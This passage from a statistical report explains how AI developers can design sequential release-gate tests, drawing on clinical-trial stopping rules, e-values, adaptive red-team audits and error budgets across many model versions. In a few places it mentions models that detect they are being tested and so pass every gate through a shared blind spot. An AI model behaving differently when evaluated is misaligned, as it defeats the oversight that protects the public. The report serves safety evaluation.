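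This flexibility can be abused, because a team could schedule extra looks whenever the results approach the boundary. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* notes that the guarantee requires the timing of looks to be independent of the results. DeMets and Lan report that, with either standard function, violating this requirement does little damage in practice, even if the team more than doubles the number of looks after seeing a strong trend. But someone who deliberately exploited a badly chosen function could double the error.

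### Stopping for futility

Researchers can also stop a trial because it has little chance of succeeding. They usually judge this by conditional power, the probability of a significant result at the end given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, put the usual cut-off at 10% to 20%. Their example is SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke. It stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients, when 20.5% of the treated group and 21.6% of the comparison group had recovered well.

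A futility boundary may be binding or non-binding. A trial must stop if it crosses a binding boundary. This slightly reduces the chance of a false success, because some trials that would have later succeeded by luck stop early, and the designer can use the reduction to relax the success boundary. But the error guarantee then fails if anyone overrules the futility boundary and continues the trial. With a non-binding boundary, the designer calculates the error as if no trial would stop for futility, so the guarantee holds even if the trial continues past the boundary. SHINE used a non-binding futility boundary.

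Both kinds reduce power, the chance of recognising a treatment that works. At an AI gate, the equivalent of stopping for futility is holding a model early because it is unlikely to qualify for release. The loss of power appears as a higher f.

### The committee and the boundary for harm

In a large trial, an independent data monitoring committee normally reviews the interim results, along with side effects and data quality, and recommends whether to continue. The people running the trial do not normally see these results. According to teaching slides from the University of Washington (2023), the sponsor makes the final decision but almost always follows the recommendation. Pocock wanted interim results kept secret because doctors who see a promising but inconclusive difference start to behave differently. AI developers have a further reason for secrecy, because a team that sees the interim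 failures can adjust the model before the next batch, and the batches would then test different models.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why such a committee needs a boundary for harm as well as for benefit. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, so doctors widely assumed the drugs saved lives. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, reports that the investigators designed a one-sided test, which tests only for benefit. At its first meeting in March 1987, before any patient had enrolled, the trial's committee recommended a stricter standard for benefit and an advisory boundary for harm.

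In September 1988 the committee saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, labelled only X and Y. These were about 5% of the deaths expected in the trial, and the committee decided to wait without asking which group had the drugs. By April 1989 there had been 33 sudden deaths on the drugs and 9 on placebo in the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. The results had crossed the boundary for harm, and the committee recommended stopping both drugs. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

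CAST was not an isolated case. In *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman present nine trials in which the treatment did harm, eight of which stopped early.

The September count was also incomplete. A later search found deaths that the clinics had not yet reported, which changed the figures from 3 and 19 to 10 and 22. The original figures would have crossed the harm boundary, but the corrected ones would not. AI evaluators face the same risk when experts have graded only part of a batch, because the easiest runs to grade may not be typical. Evaluators should wait until the whole batch is graded before applying the boundary.

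### A campaign with five looks

The developer in the running example can now plan a campaign of five overnight batches, each of 60 trials. It spends m with the Pocock-type function and sets the hold limits so that f stays below 10%. The exact binomial distribution gives this plan:

| Trials so far | m allowed so far | m used so far | Release at or below | Hold at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.30% | 0 | – | 3 failures |
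| 120 | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0 failures | 4 failures |
| 180 | 0.71% | 0.66% | 2 failures | 5 failures |
| 240 | 0.86% | 0.72% | 3 failures | 6 failures |
| 300 | 1.00% | 0.83% | 5 failures | 6 failures |

Releasing a model early is harder than holding one early. No model can pass at the first look, but three failures are enough to hold one, and 58% of dangerous models have that many by then. Over the whole campaign, f is 9.3%. An acceptable model needs 177 trials on average and a dangerous one needs 96, both well below the 230 trials of the single-look test. The SPRT averaged 166 and 68, so checking only five times adds fairly few trials.

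The hold limits are non-binding. m is 0.81% if the developer always obeys them and 0.83% if it always ignores them until the last look. The developer can therefore safely continue after three early failures if it suspects, say, a broken sandbox, provided it keeps counting those failures.

Early holds raise f. If the developer held a model early only after six failures, when release had become impossible, f would fall to 6.9%, but testing a dangerous model would take 149 trials on average instead of 96.

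Conditional power is the chance that a model will qualify given its results so far, and it depends on the failure rate assumed for the remaining trials. For example, a model with four failures after 120 trials can still qualify if it has at most one failure in the remaining 180. The chance of that is 46% if its true failure rate is 1%, but only 1.6% if the rate is the 3.3% observed so far. A developer who uses conditional power therefore has to say beforehand which assumption applies.

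The evidence behind a hold also differs from look to look. Three failures in 60 trials are 12 times as probable from a dangerous model as from an acceptable one. Six in 240 are equally probable from either, and six in 300 are about 12 times as probable from an acceptable model. The later holds therefore resemble SHINE's stop for futility, while the first resembles CAST's stop for harm. A model at the gate to general release is already in limited use, and evidence like that from the first look is a reason to reconsider that use too. The plan should therefore include a separate harm boundary for that decision.

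With the O'Brien-Fleming function, the earliest release would come at trial 180 and would require a clean record, which only 16% of acceptable models would have. That is a serious drawback when the batches are interchangeable random samples. Such a strict boundary is easier to justify if the early batches are unrepresentative, for example because the hardest scenarios take longest to build. The beta-blocker researchers chose the same boundary partly because the first patients in a trial may differ from later ones.

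### What counts as information

The fraction t measures information, so the number of trials is a good substitute only if each trial provides about the same amount. In a survival study, researchers count deaths, because a newly enrolled patient provides almost no information. The expected total has to be estimated, and the estimate can change. DeMets and Lan wrote that CAST stopped with under 10% of its expected events, while DeMets and Friedman put the figure at 15%. The figures probably differ because the researchers revised the expected number of sudden deaths from 425 to 300, since 42 deaths are 9.9% of the first number and 14% of the second.

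AI trials differ in length and difficulty, and a natural way to weight them is by how far each is expected to move the log likelihood ratio. Suppose a dangerous model fails 5% of long tasks and 1% of short ones, and an acceptable model fails 1% and 0.2%. For an acceptable model, a long task then moves the log likelihood ratio by 0.0247 on average and a short task by 0.0048, so one long task counts for about five short ones. In a campaign of 750 short tasks followed by 150 long ones, the tester has run 83% of the trials by the end of the short tasks but collected only 49% of the information. A spending function based on the number of trials would release far too much of m at that point.

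The failure rates behind these weights are guesses, but the error guarantee holds even if they are wrong, as long as the tester fixes the weights before seeing results and calculates each boundary from the trials actually run. Bad weights only use up m too quickly or too slowly. Prompts from a shared template need a lower weight, and a mistake here is more serious because correlation between trials also changes the error probabilities.

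### Do early stops exaggerate?

The main objection to interim looks is that stopping early can exaggerate the size of the effect. A trial that stops early for benefit does so when its results look unusually good, and part of that is usually luck. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a 43% reduction.

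The gap was large mainly in trials that stopped with fewer than 500 events. Having a formal stopping rule made no difference once the researchers accounted for the number of events. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the completed trials showed no significant benefit.

Critics reply that the comparison is unfair to the stopped trials. If every trial has interim looks, those that run to the end are the ones without a lucky early streak, so they understate the effect. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, studied what happens when reviewers leave out the stopped trials. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* summarises their related work, which puts the bias in the remaining trials at roughly 10–20% for adequately powered trials with one look halfway through. Combining all the trials, including the stopped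 ones, gave an "essentially unbiased" estimate. In Bassler and colleagues' own data, the ratio moved from 0.71 to 0.85 when they compared the stopped trials with all trials on the same question, which fits this criticism.

Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, argued that stopped trials overestimate effects on average, sometimes greatly. The two positions are compatible, because a collection of trials can be about right on average even if the stopped trials in it overestimate the effect. For an AI developer, Bassler's warning matters more, because a release decision typically rests on one campaign for one model, with no completed campaigns to average it with.

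The exaggeration affects the failure rate that the developer publishes, but not m or f, which describe decisions and already take the looks into account. In the five-look campaign, 30% of acceptable models pass at trial 120 with an observed failure rate of zero, although their true rate is 1%. Dangerous models held at the first look have an average observed rate of 6.9% instead of the true 5%, and an acceptable model held there has an observed rate of at least 5%. A developer who releases a model after 120 clean trials should therefore publish the upper bound of 2.5% (at 95% confidence) alongside the zero.

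Readers also need the stopping rule. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, a review of 143 such medical trials, found that 94% left out at least one of four items, such as the planned sample size or whether a stopping rule had informed the decision. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current reporting guideline, recommends that researchers state why a trial stopped and who decided. An AI system card could give the same information in two sentences.

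A spending function uses up the full error allowance by the planned end, leaving none for an extra look. If a model finishes the campaign with six failures in 300 trials, the developer cannot run another hundred trials and apply the same standard. Tests based on e-values allow such extensions. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that these tests are formally equivalent to clinical designs that allow changes partway through.

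## Stopping at a moment nobody planned

Many evaluations have no schedule for checking results. A red-teamer tries an attack, chooses the next one based on the model's response, and stops when the results seem conclusive or time runs out. Practitioners often work with only 10 to 50 test cases chosen this way, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026). Scientists also decide when to stop as they go. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

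A spending function doesn't cover this case, because here the results influence when testing stops. The tester needs a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever and for whatever reason testing stops.

### A bet against the model being dangerous

One such measure comes from gambling. In the running example (1% acceptable, 5% dangerous, f of 10%, m of 1%), suppose the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets before every trial that it will be clean. A clean trial multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. A failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the model fails exactly 5% of the time, the average multiplier is

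0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the model fails more often than that, the tester loses money on average. The stake tends to grow only if the model fails clearly less than 5% of the time, so a large stake is evidence that the model is not dangerous.

The running value of such a stake is an e-process. More generally, an e-process against a hypothesis is a quantity that is never negative and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester stops. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) call a single statistic with these properties an e-value.

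The multipliers here are the reciprocals of the likelihood ratios in Wald's test. Ramdas and colleagues explain that when both failure rates are known, no other bet makes the stake grow faster in the long run. One game is enough in this example because it is unfavourable at every failure rate above 5%. For more complicated hypotheses, *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes playing a separate game against each possibility and reporting the smallest stake.

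### Ville's inequality

In 1939 Jean Ville proved that a stake in a fair game is unlikely ever to become large. If the model is dangerous, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/m is at most m.

To prove this, suppose the tester quits as soon as the stake reaches 1/m, or after n trials if it hasn't reached that level by then. Call the final stake K. Choosing when to quit cannot make a fair game profitable, so the expected value of K is at most 1. K is also never negative, and it is at least 1/m whenever the tester quit by reaching that level. Therefore

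1 ≥ E[K] ≥ (1/m) × P(the stake reaches 1/m within n trials).

Multiplying by m shows that this probability is at most m. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds for a test with no time limit.

The proof holds whatever the tester's reason for stopping. The tester can stop with a stake of 40 and resume from 40 a month later. But the proof holds only if the tester places each bet before seeing the result and, as with Wald's test, a dangerous model has at least a 5% chance of failing whichever case the tester picks next.

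The true error is usually a little below m because the stake may jump past 1/m, some of it may remain when a limited test ends, or the game may be worse than fair. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) turns the inequality into an equation that accounts for these losses. In the running example, a dangerous model has a 0.99% chance of ever bringing the stake to 100, and a 0.82% chance of doing so within 232 trials.

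### Releasing at 100

With m at 1%, the developer releases the model when the stake reaches 100. That takes 112 clean trials in a row, compared with 110 under the SPRT's approximate boundaries.

To hold models as well, the tester can bet a second stake against the hypothesis that the model is acceptable, and hold the model when that stake reaches 1/f, or 10. Together, the two stakes are exactly equivalent to the SPRT with boundaries 1/f and m. If both failure rates are known and the tester can continue until one stake reaches its boundary, protection against unplanned stopping requires two extra clean trials.

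The disadvantage is larger when testing ends early, because Ville's inequality bounds m but not f. Suppose the tester watches only the release stake, runs out of time after 150 trials and holds every model that hasn't qualified. Only models with a clean record over the first 112 trials will have passed, so f is 68%. With 232 trials, f falls to 17%, about twice the 8.3% that the single-look test achieves with 230. The single-look test does better because it has to be valid only at the end.

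### The price of not knowing the failure rate

The bet above is designed for an acceptable model that fails 1% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, the stake takes about 560 trials on average to reach 100, whereas a bet designed for 2% would take about 380. Above 2.5% the stake tends to shrink, even though such a model is still well short of dangerous.

The usual remedy is to divide the initial stake among several bets and add up the results. The last column below shows the result of dividing it evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 5%.

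| Failures so far | SPRT: release by trial | Bet on 1%: release by trial | Bet spread over 0–5%: release by trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 112 | 126 |
| 1 | 150 | 152 | 176 |
| 2 | 190 | 192 | 218 |
| 3 | 230 | 232 | 257 |

Spreading the bet makes these tests 11% to 16% longer, which seems reasonable because it removes the need to guess the failure rate of a good model.

A tester may also want to report an estimate instead of deciding about one threshold. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, and with, say, 95% probability, every one of these intervals contains the true failure rate. To build one, the tester plays a separate game against every possible failure rate and crosses out a rate once the stake against it reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever crossing out the true rate is at most 5%.

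These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 299 clean trials, the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A confidence sequence that spreads its bets evenly over all rates from 0 to 100% gives an upper bound of 2.9%, which reaches 1% only after 984 clean trials. A tester who expects a low failure rate can get a tighter bound by concentrating the bets on low rates, but the bound may be looser if the expectation is wrong.

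Confidence sequences date to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967, and researchers are now applying them to AI models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses earlier models' results to choose the questions that will narrow the interval for a new model fastest. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) considers tests whose mix of tasks differs from the mix in deployment. If a task type makes up 10% of use but 50% of the tests, the tester multiplies its results by a weight of 0.1/0.5. With this correction, the estimate still reflects the deployment mix even if the tester chooses the test mix as testing proceeds, but very large weights widen the interval.

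Hait also calculates how much precision is lost when a developer wants a separate guarantee for each task type as well as an overall figure. In a simplified case with ten equally common types, using separate intervals makes the overall interval at least √10 (about 3.2) times as wide, and reaching a conclusion takes roughly ten times as many trials. A developer that needs only one release decision should therefore pool the results.

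### Audits that search for weak spots

When testers deliberately look for a model's weaknesses, the failure rate they find is a poor guide to its average behaviour. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a claim about failure modes instead. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's average score falls below a threshold.

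The audit tests two opposed hypotheses:

- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search will settle on a failure mode within a fixed budget of observations. Rejecting it means that the model has passed the audit.

At each step the auditor picks a group of inputs, draws a case from it and scores the answer. The auditor bets one stake against the model's null from the start, and a second against the auditor's null only when the budget runs out. The audit ends when either stake reaches 20, which gives an error probability of 5%. The two nulls can't both be true, so the auditor doesn't have to divide the 5% between them.

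The delay before the second stake is unavoidable. Zhou and colleagues prove that the probability of a valid test passing a model before the budget runs out cannot exceed the test's permitted error. Until the last permitted attempt, an auditor who would find the failure mode on that attempt may have the same results as one who would never find it.

A pass certifies fairly little on its own. It rejects the claim that every group the auditor chose after the budget ran out was below the threshold, and a poor auditor can get that result by looking in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the absence of any failure mode only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor's search is certain to end up on a failure mode whenever one exists. Random sampling combined with a model that learns to predict the scores can meet this condition in theory, but nobody can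 confirm that a human red team with two weeks to work meets it.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions. The researchers simulated a system that answered at least 85% correctly in biology and physics but did worse in chemistry, with accuracy of 25–40% in the most severe case and 60–77% in the mildest. They ran each setting 100 times, with at most 250 observations per audit. Their adaptive auditor did not know the subject labels, so it retrained a small group of neural networks after each answer to predict where the system would fail.

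The most successful test adjusted its bets to the failure rate found so far. It also spread its money across the times when the auditor might first find the weakness, since money bet before then is mostly lost. Auditors with fixed sampling plans found fewer failure modes and often passed flawed systems. When no failure mode existed, no method falsely reported one, but the better auditors needed considerably more observations to pass the system.

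Zhou and colleagues report rigorous conclusions from as few as 20 observations in some cases. An "oracle" auditor, which already knew where the failure mode was, needed 15 to 25. Samples this small can be enough to show that a system fails often in a known place, but not that a failure is rare. In the running example, showing that a failure is rare takes 112 trials, even if the system never fails in any of them.

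The second experiment audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's agreement with human annotators ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement. The test that adjusted its bets again had the most power.

Both experiments used automated auditors. Human red-teamers usually write their own cases, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the results then apply to the auditor's mix of cases, which may differ from real use. A weakness found this way is real, but it may affect less than 5% of actual inputs.

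### Stopping when the estimate is precise

In 2026, AISI released optstop, a tool that also stops evaluations early, but for a different purpose. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its two stopping rules. Both use the credible interval, which is the range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, according to the tool's statistical model. The precision rule stops testing when this interval becomes narrow enough, and the stabilisation rule stops it when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool applies the rules to repeated runs of one task and to whole groups of tasks.

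Pilditch tested optstop on nine evaluations, covering three kinds of scoring at three levels of performance. Each had about 2,000 planned trials, mostly 200 tasks repeated ten times, and the target was a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. All nine ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the early and final scores. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With pass/fail scoring, it would have saved 59% to 84%. The savings would be smaller in an evaluation with fewer planned repetitions.

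Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds at a dangerous task, because one success may be the most important result of the test. This report counts such a success as a failure. If the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so testing continues for longer. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents this as a guard against missing rare successes.

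The nine main evaluations never triggered the safeguard, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, testing continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. However, the safeguard in this test applied below 10%. Under the default threshold of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% would apparently not have triggered it.

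Stopping when an estimate is precise does not guarantee a particular miss probability. In a simplified version of the precision rule, the tester starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. A model with no failures reaches that point after 81 trials, when the interval ends just below 5%. A developer might reasonably release it, but a model with a 5% failure rate has a 1.6% chance of no failures in 81 trials. The chance of release by this route alone exceeds the permitted m of 1%.

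Pilditch makes the same distinction and recommends precision rules for describing performance rather than for choosing between hypotheses. In simulations of the pass/fail model, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Optstop also assumes that tasks come in random order, so it doesn't suit testers who choose each case based on the previous result. It could save a developer a lot of computing on routine benchmarks, but the release decision needs a test that controls m.

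### Extending a test, or keeping a deadline

Clinical statisticians have long had their own method for changing a trial partway through. After the first stage, they use the results to calculate the maximum probability of wrong approval still allowed. They may then design any second stage that stays within that limit. Brannath and Fischer show that this limit corresponds to the original permitted error multiplied by the current stake.

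This gives the developer two options when a model finishes with six failures in 300 trials. If the developer has used the e-process from the start, the stake is then 11.8 and the remaining allowance is 11.8%. The developer can continue betting, which requires 52 more clean trials, or run a final test of 42 trials that permits no failures, which a dangerous model would pass 11.6% of the time. The final test is shorter, but one failure ends it, whereas a failure under the e-process only adds about 39 clean trials. A developer that used a spending function has neither option once the 1% is used up.

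Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start instead from an ordinary test with a fixed sample size. After each observation, they calculate the probability that the completed test will reject the hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming the hypothesis is true. They stop once this probability is high enough.

For the single-look test in the running example, the method calculates the probability that a dangerous model would finish 230 trials with four or fewer failures, given the results so far. This probability starts at 0.94% and changes with each result, but its expected value after the next trial always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 95% is therefore at most 0.94%/0.95 = 0.99%, so the developer can release the model when it reaches 95% and still keep m below 1%. A model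 with no failures reaches 95% after 190 trials.

In a simulation with at most 510 observations, Holmes and Walker's method detected a real effect 91% of the time, compared with 90% for the fixed-size test and 44% for an e-process. Their method typically needed a maximum sample size only about 2% larger to match the fixed-size test's power. The comparison favours their method because it assumes a known maximum, which an e-process does not need. The gap between the e-process and the fixed-size test is also smaller in the running example, where the e-process that bets on 1% releases 83% of acceptable models within 232 trials and the single-look test releases 92% within 230.

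A developer with a firm launch date can therefore look at the results at any time and still release 92% of acceptable models by trial 230. But the guarantee ends at that trial, so a developer that may want to keep testing after a disappointing result needs to use an e-process from the first trial.

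## Adding up errors over many gates

A developer that keeps f and m low at each gate can still make errors often over a year, because it runs many gates. Each model goes through several gates, and errors combine differently across one model's gates than across successive models.

### One model at several gates

Suppose a model must pass five gates before general release, and each gate has an f of 5%. An acceptable model gets through only if none of the five gates raises a false alarm. If false alarms at different gates are independent, the chance of that is 0.95^5, or 77.4%, so the developer wrongly holds 22.6% of acceptable models at one of the gates.

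A dangerous model reaches general release only if every gate misses it. Even if each gate has an m of 20%, which is a weak test, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. For G independent gates, the overall error probabilities are

false alarm: 1 − (1 − f)^G

miss: m^G.

Under these formulas, a long chain of lenient gates seems to work well. A developer who wanted an overall f of 10% and an overall m of 1% could use five gates, each with an f of 2.1% and an m of 40%. But a model that gets past the early gates can do damage before a later one stops it, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did during internal use. A more serious drawback is that real gates do not err independently.

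Gates often share scenarios, graders and monitoring tools, and a model that detects it is being tested at one gate will probably detect it at the others. The gates can therefore have a shared blind spot, meaning a weakness common to all of them. Suppose 5% of dangerous models fall into a shared blind spot and pass every gate, while each gate misses 20% of the rest.

| Gates | Dangerous models that reach general release |
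|---|---|
| Five, fully independent | 0.03% |
| Five, with a shared blind spot of 5% | 5.0% |
| Ten, with the same shared blind spot | 5.0% |
| Three with one blind spot of 5%, two with an unrelated one of 5% | 0.5% |

The blind spot raises the overall miss probability more than 150-fold, and adding five more gates of the same kind does not lower it. Giving two of the original five gates a different blind spot cuts it tenfold. A developer who can afford one more gate should therefore choose one that uses a different kind of evidence, such as monitoring of real use, even if that gate is weaker on its own.

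The 5% is an assumption, and a developer would find the real figure hard to measure, because bad models in a shared blind spot look exactly like good ones at every gate.

### Many models, one after another

Misses add up when the developer repeats the whole process for new versions. If a share q of K versions is dangerous and the process misses each dangerous one with probability m, the chance of at least one dangerous release is

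1 − (1 − qm)^K.

With q at 10%, m at 5% and K at 40, this is 18%. The average number of dangerous releases is Kqm, or 0.2.

| m | 12 versions | 40 versions | 120 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8% | 18% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.40% | 1.2% |

(All with q at 10%.)

Here m applies to the whole chain of gates that a version passes. Five gates with a shared blind spot of 5% have a combined m of about 5%, so the top row applies to the developer. If the gates were fully independent, the chance of a dangerous release over 40 versions would be only 0.13%.

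Anthropic's Claude models give a realistic value for K. Anthropic's documentation includes separate system cards for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, mentions similar cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a card because, according to Anthropic (2026), they are two configurations of one model. The *System Card* for Sonnet 5 (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 30 June, and the card for Opus 5 is dated 24 July. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came next, again sharing one card. Anthropic's model report of 2 October covers Sonnet 5.5 and describes it as a cheaper complement to Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

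That makes at least twelve models in eleven months, counting paired configurations once. Some, like Mythos Preview, went only to selected companies, but that is still a release to a new stage. At this pace, 40 versions would take a little over three years.

False alarms also accumulate. In the running example (1% acceptable, 5% dangerous, m of 1%), f is 10%, so a developer with 36 acceptable versions among 40 would wrongly hold 3.6 of them on average.

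### Dividing a miss budget

Nobody knows q, so a developer may prefer a guarantee that holds even if every version is dangerous. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. A developer can therefore set a limit on the probability of any miss in the whole series, say 5%, and divide it among the gates, so that each gate's m is its share. If one version must pass several gates, the developer can give one share to the whole chain, but then has to know the chain's combined m.

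This is alpha spending applied across gates instead of across the looks of one test. Statisticians use the term *online multiple hypothesis testing* for the general problem, in which tests arrive one at a time and each needs a decision before the next begins. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that simple division keeps the total error within the budget however the tests depend on one another. A shared blind spot leaves the addition valid but, worse, makes the m claimed at each gate false.

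If the developer knows how many gates there will be, the obvious choice is to split the error budget equally. Forty gates get 0.125% each, and a model then needs 163 clean trials for release instead of 112 at 1%. If only 10% of versions are dangerous, the true chance of a dangerous release is about 0.5%, a tenth of the budget. The developer could then allow 1.25% per gate, but only with good evidence about q.

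For a series with no planned end, the shares must shrink quickly enough that their total is finite. A standard choice gives gate k the fraction 6/(π²k²) of the budget, because these fractions add up to exactly 1. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) mentions fractions proportional to k^−1.6, which shrink more slowly. The table divides a budget of 5% and gives the number of clean trials needed for release in brackets.

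| Gate | Equal shares, 40 gates | 6/(π²k²) | Proportional to k^−1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125% (163) | 3.04% (85) | 2.19% (93) |
| 2 | 0.125% (163) | 0.76% (119) | 0.72% (120) |
| 10 | 0.125% (163) | 0.030% (197) | 0.055% (183) |
| 40 | 0.125% (163) | 0.0019% (264) | 0.0060% (236) |
| 41 | nothing left | 0.0018% (265) | 0.0058% (237) |

Over the first 40 gates, the 6/(π²k²) series requires about a third more clean trials in total than equal shares. Another drawback is that it is most lenient with the first model and strictest with later ones, which will probably be more capable. If the number of gates is known, the mathematics doesn't require this order, so a developer could reserve larger shares for the gates where a false alarm would do the most harm.

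As the shares shrink, fewer acceptable models pass unless the tests get larger. With 230 trials at every gate, 92% of acceptable models pass when m is 1%, 60% when m is 0.125%, and only 10% when m is the 40th share of the 6/(π²k²) series. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, note more generally that under plain spending the chance of recognising a good candidate tends to zero as the series goes on.

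One way to slow this down is ADDIS-Spending, a method by Tian and Ramdas that moves to the next, smaller share only after an inconclusive test. At a gate, a test's p-value is the probability that a model right at the dangerous failure rate would do at least this well. A p-value below a low threshold λ (clearly good) or above a high threshold τ (clearly not good) leaves the next gate's share unchanged. In exchange, the method multiplies every share by τ − λ.

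For instance, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 and nine inconclusive results among the first 39 gates, the 40th gate gets 0.6 times the tenth share, or 0.018%. This is almost ten times what it would get under plain division. On average, the smaller shares make up for the gates that don't advance the series, because a dangerous model's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and so lands between the thresholds with probability τ − λ.

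Yao and colleagues extend the method to overlapping tests with interim looks. They count an unfinished test as inconclusive until it has a result, which would suit a developer testing two models at once. But their proof requires the tests to be independent, and they warn that sharing control patients can make medical trials dependent. Gates that reuse the same scenarios have a similar problem, so plain division seems safer for most developers.

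Less strict methods let the tester regain some of the error budget. Robertson and colleagues describe alpha-investing, in which each test uses some of the budget and each discovery restores some. At a gate, each release would count as a discovery. These methods control the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of releases that are dangerous. A limit of 5% would allow about two dangerous models in 40 releases. That may be fine for a company running thousands of website experiments, but it is a poor fit for releases where one miss could be catastrophic.

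### Scrivens's impossibility result

If the shares must shrink and fewer good models pass as they do, a developer might run out of useful releases. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) claims to prove that this happens under fairly broad conditions. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

Scrivens considers a system that keeps proposing changes to itself and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. He defines success as a finite sum of m over all gates, which keeps total risk bounded, and an infinite sum of 1 − f, so that the system never runs out of accepted improvements.

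The gate sees some measurement of each version, and the measurements of safe and unsafe versions overlap. To lower m, the gate has to accept only those measurements that unsafe versions rarely produce, and because of the overlap it loses safe versions too. Hölder's inequality, a standard tool for bounding integrals, gives

1 − f ≤ C × m^β,

where β is between 0 and 1 and C depends on the overlap. Now let m shrink as a power law, c/k^p with p above 1. The share of safe versions accepted at gate k is then at most a constant divided by k^(pβ). If β is close enough to 1, pβ is also above 1 and the sum is finite. With p = 2 and β = 3/4, for example, the accepted share falls at least as fast as 1/k^1.5. Bounded risk has forced bounded benefit, and the 6/(π²k²) series is one of the schedules that the theorem covers.

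For a finite number of gates N and a total budget B, Scrivens gives the exact maximum when the measurements follow two bell curves of equal width:

accepted safe versions = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for spending functions, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and Δ is the separation, the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Equal shares achieve this maximum, which supports using them when the number of gates is known. A budget of 5% over 50 gates leaves an m of 0.1% at each:

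| Separation Δ | Safe versions accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 82% |

The practical conclusion depends almost entirely on Δ. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 on three simulated robots. At that separation, a gate accepts safe versions only slightly more often than unsafe ones.

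Those measurements are weak evidence about large AI models. The controllers had between 496 and 1,824 parameters, and the classifiers inspected the parameters without running the controller. A gate that observes behaviour would normally separate the two groups much better. Scrivens also tested eighteen classifier configurations on a 240-parameter controller and reports that all failed the two conditions. But most ran at a fixed threshold with a constant m, and any constant m above zero makes an infinite sum diverge. The experiments therefore illustrate the definition of failure more than they test the theorem.

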